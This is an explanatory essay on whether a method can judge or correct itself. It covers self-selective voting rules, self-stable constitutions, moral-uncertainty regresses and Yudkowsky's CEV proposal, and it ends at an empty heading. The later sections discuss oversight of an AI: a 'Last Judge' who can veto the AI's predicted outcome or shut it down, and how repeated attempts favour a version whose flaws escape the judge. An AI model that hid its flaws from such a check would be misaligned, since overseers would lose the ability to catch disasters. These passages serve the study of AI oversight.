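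A consequentialist can answer that her theory gives people the aim of choosing the acts with the best results, and that nobody can choose which moral theory is true. It is hard to see how a theory fails by its own standard if nobody could have done better. Preston-Roedder thinks the absence of any act makes the conflict worse, because the conflict is in the content of the principles themselves. Even if he is right, the argument gives only a reason that other reasons can outweigh, and people can disagree about which moral status would be better to have. Preston-Roedder mentions Shelly Kagan's suggestion that it might also be desirable to matter so much that others may be harmed for your sake.

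### The dispute over a selective CEV

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, treated CEV as a tool for reaching values it does not define. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, posted by a user called Phlebas no later than November 2011, proposed that the first version of the procedure should extrapolate the wishes of a small group instead of everyone's. Phlebas suggested the winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize.

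Some of the reasons were practical. Even if engineers could scan one brain in enough detail, they might not be able to afford seven billion scans, and many people would refuse. A fairly uniform group would also have fewer conflicting wishes, which would make it easier to get any result at all. Phlebas concluded that if the programmers could do only the smaller job well, a procedure run on a few people might capture humanity's wishes better than the same procedure run on everyone, so the universal version isn't correct "by definition".

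This is less paradoxical than it sounds. Suppose a town of 10,000 wants to know how many residents would support a swimming pool if they understood the costs, and the true figure is 55 per cent. It could send everyone a leaflet, but the leaflet leaves out the heating bills and 70 per cent say yes. Or it could pick 400 residents at random and take them through the full accounts. The standard error of that result is

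√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller survey would come within 5 points of the truth about 95 per cent of the time. The leaflet is out by 15 points, although it consulted everybody.

The example depends on picking people at random, but Nobel laureates are far from a random sample. One commenter objected that they differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which CEV is already supposed to supply, and that great scientists aren't known to be better people. Another pointed out that the programmers could use a random sample, or volunteers who had passed a test for sociopathy. Phlebas could make the same point about definitions with either group instead of the laureates.

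The user wedrifid was wary of any argument that "CEV is better for everyone than CEV". If using a subset of people were the most practical way to carry out CEV, even a barely competent AI could work that out for itself.

Phlebas replied that this might well be likely but wasn't logically necessary. The AI would know a lot, but the programmers would have specified what counts as a person "knowing more". If they specified it badly, the AI would faithfully calculate what badly extrapolated people want. It might then replace the procedure with one those people preferred, which could be just as poor, though whether such replacements tend to repair a bad start is a separate question. Programmers working with a few minds could at least study them closely and run tests, which they couldn't do with billions.

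Phlebas is right about the definition, and wedrifid's reply tacitly assumes that the AI's goal is to find out what humanity wants. Only then would the AI look for a better way to find out. If its goal is to carry out the procedure as written, it may recognize that the procedure is crude and have no reason to change it. In the town, a clerk whose job was to count the leaflets could know all about the heating bills and still report 70 per cent. To get the help wedrifid expects, the programmers would have to describe the target to the AI separately from the method, which CEV was supposed to make unnecessary.

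A similar exchange took place under *Beginning resources for CEV research*, a reading list that the user lukeprog posted on LessWrong around the same time. One commenter, much like Yudkowsky, wanted defenders of CEV to emphasise that it would take any objection into account. Another replied that this assumes CEV works as intended and that the intention was right, which is what the objector doubts. This second commenter called CEV "a constructed artifact that could well be a wrong thing to construct" and said its defenders need to explain how it would reach the right decision, including how it would tell good objections from bad ones.

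The first commenter denied claiming that CEV was right by definition. Lukeprog added that an objection could be left out if nobody scanned the objector's brain, or if the value behind it was eliminated by whatever vote the procedure used to combine people's wishes. Another participant noted that without a method of aggregation the outcome is "basically undefined", so it is hard to say whose objections would remain.

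### Checking a method against its target

The town could discover that its leaflet was misleading by going through the full accounts with some of the people who answered it. But that is another procedure, and a sceptic can ask how the town knows it is any better. It can seem that people only compare methods with each other, and never with the values the methods are meant to reach.

Courts have the same problem, because nobody can directly observe whether a man robbed a shop last March. A DNA test, a train ticket that puts him in another city, or someone else's confession can persuade people that a jury wrongly convicted him. Each can mislead, but for different reasons, so if they all suggest he is innocent, the most likely explanation is that he didn't do it.

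It is harder to find independent checks on what people value. Suppose the residents want a pool after reading the accounts, and still want one after using the pool in the next town for a month. They may have wanted it all along, in some sense, or they may have come to want it because of both experiences. A DNA test doesn't change whether a man is guilty, but a month of swimming can change how much someone values a pool. If the residents had opposed the pool after reading the accounts but wanted it after the month of swimming, somebody would have to decide which response showed what they really valued.

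People also disagree about what the target is. In *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, another online discussion of CEV, a commenter argues that an AI shouldn't promote people's extrapolated values when these conflict with their actual ones. The commenter's example is someone who wants a blue box without knowing that it contains death. She already wants not to die, so her present values conflict, and the AI can refuse her the box without appealing to her extrapolated values.

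Phlebas could accept that verdict. But the man in the earlier example would give up his revenge on the Capulets only after a long talk. If nothing he wants now counts against that revenge, an AI that stopped him would meet Phlebas's target but not the commenter's. Watching the AI more closely wouldn't tell us which target is right.

Phlebas's target is also defined by a procedure, since humanity's best-extrapolated wishes are whatever an ideal extrapolation would return. A written version of CEV is a tool for reaching that result, but the ideal extrapolation isn't a tool for reaching anything further. Someone appalled by the ideal extrapolation's result is therefore in the same position as the person who defined the best outcome as whatever the Borda count elects. A defender of the tool view can avoid this by choosing a target that doesn't involve a procedure, such as people's welfare. But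 she then has to say what welfare is, and one popular answer is that welfare is getting what you would want if you were fully informed.

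## The view that a sound method must choose itself

People can use a voting rule to choose among voting rules, including itself, even if they disagree about what a voting rule should achieve. On this view, a rule that picks one of its rivals is inconsistent, even if nobody objects to the candidates it elects. A critic can make this complaint using only the rule and the voters' ballots, without a theory of welfare or an account of what people really want.

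### Putting the rules on the ballot

Voters have to rank the rules before any rule can choose among them. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, derives these rankings from how the voters rank the candidates. If the Borda count would elect b and plurality would elect a, anyone who prefers b to a ranks the Borda count above plurality. A rule is self-selective on a profile (a set of voters' rankings of the candidates), against a given list of rivals, if it picks itself over those rivals when applied to the voters' rankings of the rules. It is universally self-selective if it does so on every profile and against every finite list of rivals.

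Voters are indifferent between two rules that elect the same candidate, and Koray lets them break such ties in any way. A rule passes if it picks itself under at least one way of breaking the ties. This test is lenient, but Koray and Slinko point out that only a rule that ignored the ballots could pick itself under every way of breaking them.

Plurality fails this test on the nine-voter profile, where it loses to the Borda count by five first places to four.

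The Borda count runs into the same trouble with a different set of ballots.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |

Under the Borda count, candidate b wins with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c, although three of the five voters rank a first. Suppose the voters now use the Borda count to choose between itself and the Condorcet rule, which elects the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. The Condorcet rule elects a, so the three voters who rank a first prefer that rule. With only two options, a first place is worth one point and a second place nothing, so the Borda count loses to the Condorcet rule by 3 points to 2.

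The Condorcet rule seems safer because, when it has a winner, a majority prefers that winner to any other option a rival rule might choose. But sometimes no option beats all the others. When three friends are choosing a holiday, for example, a majority may prefer the beach to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the beach.

| Friend | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Iris | coast, lakes, mountains |
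| Jon | lakes, mountains, coast |
| Kit | mountains, coast, lakes |

The friends prefer the coast to the lakes, the lakes to the mountains, and the mountains to the coast, each by two votes to one. Whatever rule they use, two of them would prefer some other result. If it picks the coast, Jon and Kit would both rather go to the mountains, so they would prefer the rule "Kit decides everything", which would pick the mountains. If the friends settle two-way contests by majority, they will then vote to put Kit in charge. If their rule picked the lakes, they would put Iris in charge instead, and if it picked the mountains, they would choose Jon.

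Any rule that decides between two options by majority therefore has a rival that beats it here. By May's theorem, this includes every rule that treats voters alike and options alike and responds properly when votes change.

### Why only a dictatorship passes

Koray proved a more general result about rules that always return a single winner. A rule is neutral if it ignores the names of the options, so that swapping two options' names on every ballot swaps their results. It is unanimous if it chooses any option that everybody ranks first. With three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that the same voter's first choice always wins.

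A dictatorship passes this test. If Kit decides everything, no rival method can give him a better result than his favourite, so he can always rank "Kit decides everything" first.

It is harder to show that no other rule passes. Suppose a rule elects a from three candidates, and a rival rule elects b on the same ballots. Voters rank the two rules as they rank a and b. Since a neutral rule ignores names, it picks itself over this rival only if it would pick a over b in a two-candidate contest. The same goes for a rival that elects c. A self-selective rule must therefore elect the same winner when losing candidates drop out. This is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of Arrow's five conditions. The Borda count violates it in the five-voter example, where b wins but would lose to a by 3 to 2 if c withdrew.

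Another of Arrow's conditions, the Pareto condition, follows. If everybody prefers *a* to *b*, then *b* can't win, because it would also have to beat *a* in a contest between the two, where everybody ranks *a* first.

From this point the proof resembles Arrow's. Because withdrawals never change the winner, the rule's choices between pairs form a consistent ranking: if it picks a over b and b over c, it picks a over c. A group of voters is decisive if the rule follows them even when everyone else has the opposite preference. Suppose Iris and Jon together are decisive. Both prefer the lakes to the mountains, so the lakes beat the mountains. If the lakes beat the coast, the rule has followed Jon against both of the others. If the coast beats the lakes, it must beat the mountains too, and the rule has followed Iris against both of the others. Either way, one of the two is decisive alone. In a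 larger society, we can split decisive groups like this until only one voter remains.

Koray also connected his test to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which, when three or more options can win, only a dictatorship never gives anyone a reason to vote dishonestly. He showed that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective exactly when it is immune to dishonest voting and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Requiring a rule to choose itself therefore imposes some of the most disputed conditions in the subject, even though it may sound like a modest request for consistency. Anyone who thinks Arrow's conditions are too demanding has the same reason to think that Koray's test is.

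### Which rivals should count

Koray and Slinko thought the test was too strong to be useful, partly because to pass it a rule must defeat even the "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using". In one of their examples, three voters use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and the dictatorship of the first voter, and the dictatorship wins two to one.

They proposed that a society should first adopt a constitution that limits the available rules. For example, the constitution might allow only rules that never choose an option when everybody prefers some other option. A rule then only has to choose itself over rivals that the constitution permits.

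With three or more voters, this change lets in only one new kind of rule, which Koray and Slinko call a Pareto antidictatorship. It discards every option that all voters rank below the same alternative, then picks the remaining option that one selected voter likes least. On the nine-voter profile, it discards nothing. If the selected voter is one of the four who rank the candidates in the order a, b, c, the rule elects c, even though seven of the nine voters prefer b to c.

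Koray and Slinko defend this odd rule by arguing that its choice is always efficient, depends on everybody's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. But that last claim holds only if the selected voter votes honestly. If she reversed the order of her ballot, the rule would elect a, her favourite.

Banning dictatorships from the list of rivals also wouldn't help much. The proof only requires that, for each option the constitution allows on a profile, some available rule picks it. In *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain* (2003), Koray and Ünel limited the rivals to rules that use only first choices, as plurality does, and still found that only dictatorships pass.

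Koray's test makes a rule compete with a long list of rivals at once, whereas real societies usually compare their rule with a single alternative. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives the example of Switzerland, where 66.8 per cent voted in 1918 to introduce proportional representation. The paper proves that a neutral rule chooses itself against every single rival exactly when it chooses itself against every list, so testing against one rival at a time also leaves only dictatorships.

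The paper has a more encouraging result for profiles in which one candidate beats every other head to head. On these profiles, the Condorcet rule is the only rule that is neutral and unanimous, treats all voters alike, and chooses itself. It chooses itself because a majority always prefers its winner to any other candidate a rival rule might elect. Any other rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike elects someone else on at least one of these profiles, where a majority would vote to replace it with the Condorcet rule.

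This result is a good reason to favour the Condorcet rule if cycles like the holiday one are rare. In some settings they can't arise. Suppose three flatmates want the thermostat at 17, 19 and 22 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Then 19 beats anything colder and anything warmer by at least two votes to one. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Altuntaş (2011), in *Measuring Self-Selectivity via Generalized Condorcet Rules*, reports that Ünel found a class of non-dictatorial self-selective rules for single-peaked preferences.

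Real referendums also show that whether a rule chooses itself depends on who is voting. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* mentions that New Zealand's voters replaced first-past-the-post in 1993, with 53.6 per cent in favour of a mixed system, while in 2011 67.9 per cent of British voters chose to keep first-past-the-post instead of adopting the instant run-off. Those voters had to think about future elections, though, rather than compare the winners of a single election they already knew about.

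### Constitutions that survive their own amendment rule

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study voters who have to choose a voting rule before they know what proposal they will use it on. The members of a club will eventually vote on whether to keep things as they are or make some change. A voting rule is a quota, the number of votes a change needs to pass. Each member has some probability of favouring the change, independently of the others, and ranks quotas only by how likely the club's decision is to match their own preference.

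A quota is self-stable if, for every alternative quota, too few members prefer the alternative to adopt it under the current quota. Barbera and Jackson require less of a rule than Koray does, because the current quota only has to avoid losing to an alternative and doesn't have to beat it.

As long as the quota for passing a change is at least a simple majority, a vote on the quota can alter the outcome only while members are still uncertain about what they will want. Suppose a change needs four votes out of five, and three members already know that they favour the proposal in front of them. They would like to lower the quota to three, but that also takes four votes, which they don't have.

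At the earlier stage, if a club has an odd number of members who all have the same chance of favouring a change, everybody wants simple majority rule. This is true even if the chance is only 1 in 100, though a high quota might seem to suit such conservative people better. Suppose three members of a club of five turn out to favour the change. Each member is more likely to be one of those three than one of the other two, so beforehand she wants the three to win.

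Members who differ in how likely they are to favour a change prefer different quotas. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three members each have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. The first three prefer a quota of two, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four.

| Current quota | Members who want to change it | Quota they would move to |
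|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 2 |
| 2 | Fourth and fifth | 3 |
| 3 | First, second and third | 2 |
| 4 | First to fourth | 3 |
| 5 | All five | 4 |

In every row, the members who want to change the quota have enough votes to do it, so no quota is self-stable. The club could alternate between quotas of two and three indefinitely.

The club can avoid this instability by having a separate rule for amendments. A quota of two is unstable here only because the two members who dislike it are enough to change it. If changing the quota takes three votes, those two can't do it, and nobody else wants to. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has a stable arrangement of this kind. For ordinary business, it can use the median of its members' favourite quotas, which is two in this club, and for amendments it can require at least a simple majority. Simple majority rule with unanimity for amendments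 is also always stable.

With a quota of two out of five, two members can pass a change and two others can reverse it the following week. Barbera and Jackson discuss this problem with quotas below a majority. If a club rules out such quotas from the start, it always has a self-stable quota, even without a separate amendment rule.

California provides a real case of instability. Until 2000, a school bond needed the approval of two thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which was below both the old threshold and the new one.

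### Rules for choosing the rule

Somebody also has to choose the amendment rule. In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem for constitutions. If a group needs a rule to choose its rule, it needs another rule to choose that one, and so on. Barbera and Jackson say that Buchanan and Tullock then avoided the problem by concentrating on unanimous consent. Barbera and Jackson's own constitutions have only two levels, though they mention that one could add a rule for amending the amendment rule.

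The regress can be harmless if going up another level doesn't change who wins. Suppose ten voters rank three candidates in the order a, b, c, and another four rank them b, c, a. Plurality and the Borda count both elect a. Antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, elects b. The voters then choose among the three rules. The ten like plurality and the Borda count equally, since both elect a, so they have to break the tie somehow.

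| Voters | Ranking of the rules |
|---|---|
| 4 | Plurality, Borda count, antiplurality |
| 6 | Borda count, plurality, antiplurality |
| 4 | Antiplurality, plurality, Borda count |

On these ballots, plurality picks the Borda count, while the Borda count and antiplurality both pick plurality. No rule picks itself, and the three don't all pick the same rule. But the voters end up with *a* whichever rule they follow, so they have no reason to go any further.

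This happens often under some assumptions. Suppose there are a very large electorate, three candidates and these three rules, and each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings. In about 98 per cent of cases, the voters can break their ties so that all three rules lead to the same candidate after a finite number of steps. But real voters' opinions aren't random in this way. The calculation also assumes that everyone already agrees to consider only these three rules, and a voter who wants a fourth could question who chose them.

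In the remaining cases, each rule elects a different candidate. Koray and Slinko give an example of the same problem with 19 voters and four rules.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, c, b, d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 5 | c, a, b, d |
| 6 | d, b, a, c |

The Borda count elects a, the Condorcet rule elects b, plurality with a run-off between the top two elects c, and plurality elects d. Since each rule elects a different candidate, the voters rank the rules as they rank the candidates, so each rule picks itself. The same happens at every higher level. All four rules pass the test on this profile, so the test does not settle whom to elect.

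### What passing and failing prove

Dictatorships show most clearly that choosing itself is little evidence that a rule is sound. "Iris decides", "Jon decides" and "Kit decides" all pass Koray's test against every possible list of rivals, yet the friends end up in three different places depending on which rule they use. Without the requirement of unanimity, a rule that always gives Kit his *least* favourite option passes too, because Kit likes no rule less than that one, and so it picks itself.

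Defenders can reply that self-selection is only one requirement for a sound method, alongside treating all voters alike and all options alike. But once cycles are possible, no rule meets all of these requirements, so defenders have to say that every fair method for three or more options is unsound. They could accept this as bad news about voting in general, as some people treat Arrow's theorem. A rule's failure to choose itself would then give nobody a reason to prefer another fair rule.

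Altuntaş makes the test more informative by making it a matter of degree, so that a rule does better if it chooses itself against more rivals. She tests rules against a family based on the Condorcet rule. Each member has a threshold, and a candidate qualifies if at least that share of the voters prefers that candidate to each of the others. She shows that a member of this family chooses itself against stricter members but can lose to more lenient ones.

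One of her examples has five voters and four options. No option meets a threshold of one half, so the rule with that threshold falls back on option 1, which all five voters rank below option 2. A rule with a threshold of one third picks option 2, so all five would vote to switch to that rule. This failure reveals a defect, because a rule shouldn't have a fallback that everybody likes less than another available option. But when the holiday friends vote to put Kit in charge, they would have voted to replace any other result too. The way a rule fails therefore matters as well as how often it fails.

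It's also doubtful that the Borda count fails by its own standard when it loses to the Condorcet rule. In the five-voter example, b wins because the two voters who rank a last have more effect on the totals than the three who rank b second. Supporters of the Borda count usually want it to use this information about how far apart voters rank a and b. When only two rules are on the ballot, each voter can only put one above the other, so the information is lost and the Borda count gives the same result as simple majority rule. A critic may object that how voters rank c has no bearing on the choice between a and b, but this objection again assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which supporters of the Borda count never accepted.

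Choosing candidates and choosing rules may be different jobs. A tennis club can use a knockout tournament to find its best player without thinking that it should use one to choose between tournament formats. The analogy isn't perfect, because voting rules, unlike tournaments, can be used to choose between almost any options. But if a club adopted majority voting because it was quick and everyone understood it, those reasons might not apply to choosing a voting rule, which the club does once in 50 years.

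Koray's voters also care only about who wins. Koray and Slinko mention Houy's approach, in which people judge rules for their own sake, and they grant that a voter might object to dictatorship on ethical grounds even when it would benefit her. Jon might want to go to the mountains and still refuse to let Kit decide everything. If he refuses, the friends' rule may survive, but only because Jon values having a say. Koray and Slinko think a future theory might combine both kinds of reason. Such a theory would be closer to how people choose constitutions, but the result would depend even more on the voters' values and less on the method.

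The best practical reply is that people are unlikely to keep a method they would vote to replace. Barbera and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure, and a group that keeps changing its rules may find it hard to do anything else. They also say they aren't trying to show which constitutions are better. A constitution can last just because it is hard to change. Suppose the five-member club requires four votes for ordinary changes and all five to alter that quota. This constitution is self-stable, because the fifth member likes a quota of four best and can block any change. The other four would all prefer a quota of three, and the constitution's stability doesn't show that their complaint is wrong.

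## The view that a method may start wrong and correct itself

The five-member club's constitution lasts because one contented member can block every change. Someone who wants a good method rather than a permanent one might prefer a method that people can use to find and fix its own faults. Such a method may start out worse than one that is never corrected and still end up better. On this view, a bad verdict counts heavily against a method only if the method can't improve in response.

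CEV is an especially ambitious proposal of this kind. Yudkowsky intended it as an initial dynamic, a first version that programmers would write and that could later replace itself. Before replacing itself, it would have to handle wishes that are confused or hard to predict.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of someone's wishes, though he expected to replace them with something more elegant. One is spread, which is how unpredictable the wish is. Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. Another is muddle, which is how far the wish contradicts itself. Fred's wish is muddled if he would turn down a banana but complain if he didn't get one.

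Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to him, but only after a long education. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

For example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, at a medium distance, doesn't include killing Steve. But Yudkowsky wouldn't let Fred's friends reason like this in everyday life, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should take it no further.

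These measures also affect how CEV combines people's wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. CEV also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

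Two further clauses let people's wishes shape the procedure itself. Yudkowsky wanted our volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the procedure checks whether Fred wants his hatred to count before it works out what Fred wants. He also wanted it "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which covers the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

### A first version that is good enough

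Yudkowsky complained that others who proposed moral principles for an AI never asked what would happen if their principles were wrong. CEV was supposed to make such mistakes less harmful. Its programmers would have to do their best, but they wouldn't have to get everything right, because they could use the first version to ask what procedure people would prefer. People might prefer a better way of extrapolating wishes, or a procedure that doesn't extrapolate wishes at all. Yudkowsky compared this to building an AI that is just intelligent enough to improve its own code.

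The first version of the method still has to be good enough to answer very complicated questions about what people want. Similarly, a poor speller can use a dictionary to correct her mistakes only if she can read it and suspects she might be wrong.

The starting method also mustn't rule out later improvements. Yudkowsky's original rules made the influence of a wish depend on how many people agreed with it and how strongly. Within days he worried that these rules would be too hard to escape. A rule that every change requires a compromise also applies to changing that rule.

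Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for starting with a collective procedure instead of giving each person whatever that person's own extrapolated self would want. The collective procedure could still result in each person's wishes operating separately, but once they did, nobody could change the rules for how they interact. He granted that libertarians, who would object to the collective procedure, might be right, but he chose it because people could undo it if it proved to be a mistake.

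Arbital applies this reasoning to other mammals. If animals' wishes ought to count, extrapolated humans will presumably realise this and include them. If the programmers include them from the start and are wrong to do so, the animals might outvote any attempt to correct the mistake. But as Arbital notes, the same argument supports starting with only the people who built the AI, since they too could add everyone else later. Arbital argues against this conclusion mainly by appealing to fairness and to the danger of a fight over who controls the AI. These may be good reasons, but they don't depend on the method's ability to correct itself.

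### Not knowing how to weigh moral views

One person can face a smaller version of this problem. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, describes a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees with the same disease. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as ours. If it counts for nothing, giving the man the whole dose is worth 100 and splitting it among all three patients is worth 99. If it counts as much as ours, giving the chimpanzees the whole dose is worth 200 and splitting it is worth 199. MacAskill thinks it would be morally reckless not to split the dose. But splitting is not the best option on either view, so a rule of acting on one's favourite view would never recommend it.

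Susan therefore needs to know which method to use for weighing moral views, and she could be unsure about that too. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives an example in which the methods conflict. George can have 100 units of wellbeing for certain, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2,500 units and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. He is 30 per cent confident in a view that judges gambles by their average result, which here is 250. He is 70 per cent confident in a more cautious view that averages the square roots of the results. Tarsney scales both views so that 100 units for certain is worth 100, which makes the gamble worth 50 on the cautious view.

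| | Gamble | Certain 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First view (30 per cent) | 250 | 100 |
| Cautious view (70 per cent) | 50 | 100 |
| Average of the two views | 110 | 100 |
| Average of their square roots | 9.7 | 10 |

George should gamble if he takes an ordinary average of the two views, but not if he averages their square roots. But he was unsure how to treat risk in the first place, and using either method seems to assume an answer. He could weigh the two methods by how plausible he finds them, but he would need another method to do that.

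Tarsney sets out the resulting regress as an argument. Suppose that whether a rule binds you depends on what you believe about it. If you have some doubt about the rule, you can't simply follow it, because you also have to allow for its rivals. That requires a higher rule, which a rational person will also have some doubt about. You would therefore have to consult an infinite series of rules before doing anything. Rationality can't require this, so at least one rule must bind people whatever they believe about it.

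One way to resist this conclusion is to show that the series settles down. Suppose that the methods George considers value the gamble at anything from 40 to 120, a gap of 80. Suppose also that each higher level of methods only gives values inside the range below it, and narrows the gap by at least a quarter. After ten levels the gap is no more than

80 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 4.5

and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The methods may never agree exactly, but their values close in on a single number, known as a fixed point because going up another level wouldn't change it. George doesn't need to be certain of any particular method for this to work.

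George has to accept some strong assumptions. All the methods must measure value on a common scale where the size of a difference means something, which excludes views that only rank options and views that put keeping promises above any amount of happiness. He also has to give no credence to methods that go outside the range. And each level has to narrow the gap by enough, because a gap that keeps shrinking may never close. If the first level removes a quarter of the gap, the next a ninth of what remains, the next a sixteenth, and so on, a gap of 80 shrinks to 60, then to about 53, then to 50, but never falls below 40.

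The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, whose work Tarsney discusses, hoped for a weaker result in which each step up the series would eliminate some options for good. He admitted that he hadn't shown this. Tarsney is doubtful, because at every level almost any option has some conceivable rule that favours it. Even if the series left George with a short list, he would need a rule permitting him to choose from it, and he could doubt that rule too.

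Sepielli also suggested that people can act without resolving every doubt, because they can be uncertain without feeling lost. He wouldn't bet his life on what the strings of a guitar are, but he can play a chord on one without wondering about it, whereas on a banjo he has to try. Tarsney objects that a reckless choice doesn't become reasonable because the person making it feels no doubt. Sepielli partly agrees, and says that higher rules make our choices less reckless but don't remove the recklessness altogether.

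Brian Weatherson accepts that some standard must apply even to people who sincerely reject it. He would rather that standard be about what is really valuable than about the technicalities of handling uncertainty. On his view, George's doubts about morality don't change what George ought to do. Tarsney wants to keep the idea that people should allow for such doubts, so he exempts only the enkratic principle from them. Roughly, this is the principle that people should act on their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. He thinks it can bind even someone who doubts it, because being rational consists in following it.

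Stopping here is attractive, although Tarsney leaves open exactly what the principle requires. One version requires people to choose the option with the highest expected value. A weaker version forbids an option only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. George must gamble under the first version but may choose either option under the second.

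Tarsney adds that people with limited time needn't think forever. Someone choosing an ice cream might first favour mint chocolate chip, switch to chocolate raspberry after half a minute's thought, and then order because more thought isn't worth the wait. This explains why it can be reasonable to stop correcting a method, but it doesn't show that the corrections so far were improvements.

### Where the corrections come to rest

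Yudkowsky noticed a related circularity in his own proposal. If you try to find out what wisdom is by asking how you would define it if you were wiser, you need a definition of wisdom to say what "wiser" means. You can instead ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, then ask how the person who gave that definition would improve it, and continue until the answers stop changing.

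An invented example shows how such a process can work. A charity's trustees divide their budget by two methods, a vote and a scoring exercise, and take a weighted average of the results. They also use both methods to decide what the weights should be. The vote gives voting a weight of 0.8 and scoring a weight of 0.2. The scoring exercise gives voting 0.4 and scoring 0.6. If voting has a weight of *w* this year, then next year it will have

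0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

The table follows the weight on voting from two very different starts.

| Year | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Both columns approach 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for scoring. At 2/3, another round changes nothing, since 0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3. A bad choice of starting weights therefore does no lasting harm, as a defender of self-correction would hope.

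But if each method gives itself all the weight, next year's weights are always the same as this year's, so a wrong start is never corrected. Trustees who start with a weight of 0.1 on voting will stay there, and so will trustees who start with 0.9.

Even when the weights settle in one place, it may be the wrong place, because repeated averaging gives more weight to a method that rates itself highly. If the scoring exercise had given itself 0.95 instead of 0.6, the weight on voting would settle at 1/5 instead of 2/3, although the scoring exercise would be no better at identifying good causes.

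Other processes have several stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one they reach. Under majority voting, for example, a golf club of 100 men might vote 60 to 40 against admitting women. If the club had also started with 100 women, and all of them had joined the 40 men in supporting mixed membership, it would have stayed mixed by 140 votes to 60.

CEV has an advantage over the golf club because it is based on what the men would want if they knew more. If the opposition rests on mistakes about what mixed clubs are like, eleven of the 60 might change their minds, which would be enough. But some of them may simply prefer a club without women. Yudkowsky worried that something similar was a real possibility on a larger scale. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to rewrite the procedure to exclude everyone else. The ability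 to change the method would then make it worse.

He also accepted that different satisfactory starts might lead to different end points, each the best by its own criterion. The procedure might compare them and single one out, but if it didn't, he was content as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". That seems sensible, but the standard doesn't come from the end points themselves, since a nasty one could also be the best by its own criterion.

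### The last judge

If a method can settle on a bad result, somebody outside it may need to check that result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome the AI predicted and could approve or veto it, but not ask for changes. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether a judge would be necessary, but he thought no one should trust a procedure to check itself until it had proved better at checking than its programmers.

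The judge could rely only on present-day opinions. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks even most abolitionists would be disgusted by marriages between black and white people. A judge from 1800 might well have vetoed that future for this reason. If our own morality still has a long way to go, we should expect a good future to contain something that horrifies us too.

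In his harder case, a future society might let infants develop into something other than adult humans, because an infant's mind doesn't contain a wish to become one. The judge would see grieving parents and read learned philosophical defences of the practice, and would have to decide whether this was moral progress or a reason to turn off the AI.

Disasters are easier to recognise, and a judge who was often wrong could still be useful. Suppose 10 of 100 procedures would be disastrous, and a judge stops nine of those ten but also wrongly stops 27 of the 90 good ones. Of the 64 she lets through, only one is disastrous, so the risk has fallen from 10 per cent to under 2 per cent. Whether this is worth the loss of 27 good procedures depends on what happens after a veto. If the programmers can safely try again, a wrongful veto does little more than delay them.

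But trying again gives the programmers more influence over the future, because they can choose the outcome they like. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. He measured the programmers' influence by the information needed to pick an outcome, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits for one of three and four bits for one of sixteen. He thought a team that needed sixteen attempts was incompetent.

Arbital adds that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. For example, if every version is disastrous and the judge misses one disaster in ten, the chance that she approves one is about 27 per cent within three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and about 72 per cent within twelve.

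### Debugging a procedure or choosing its answers

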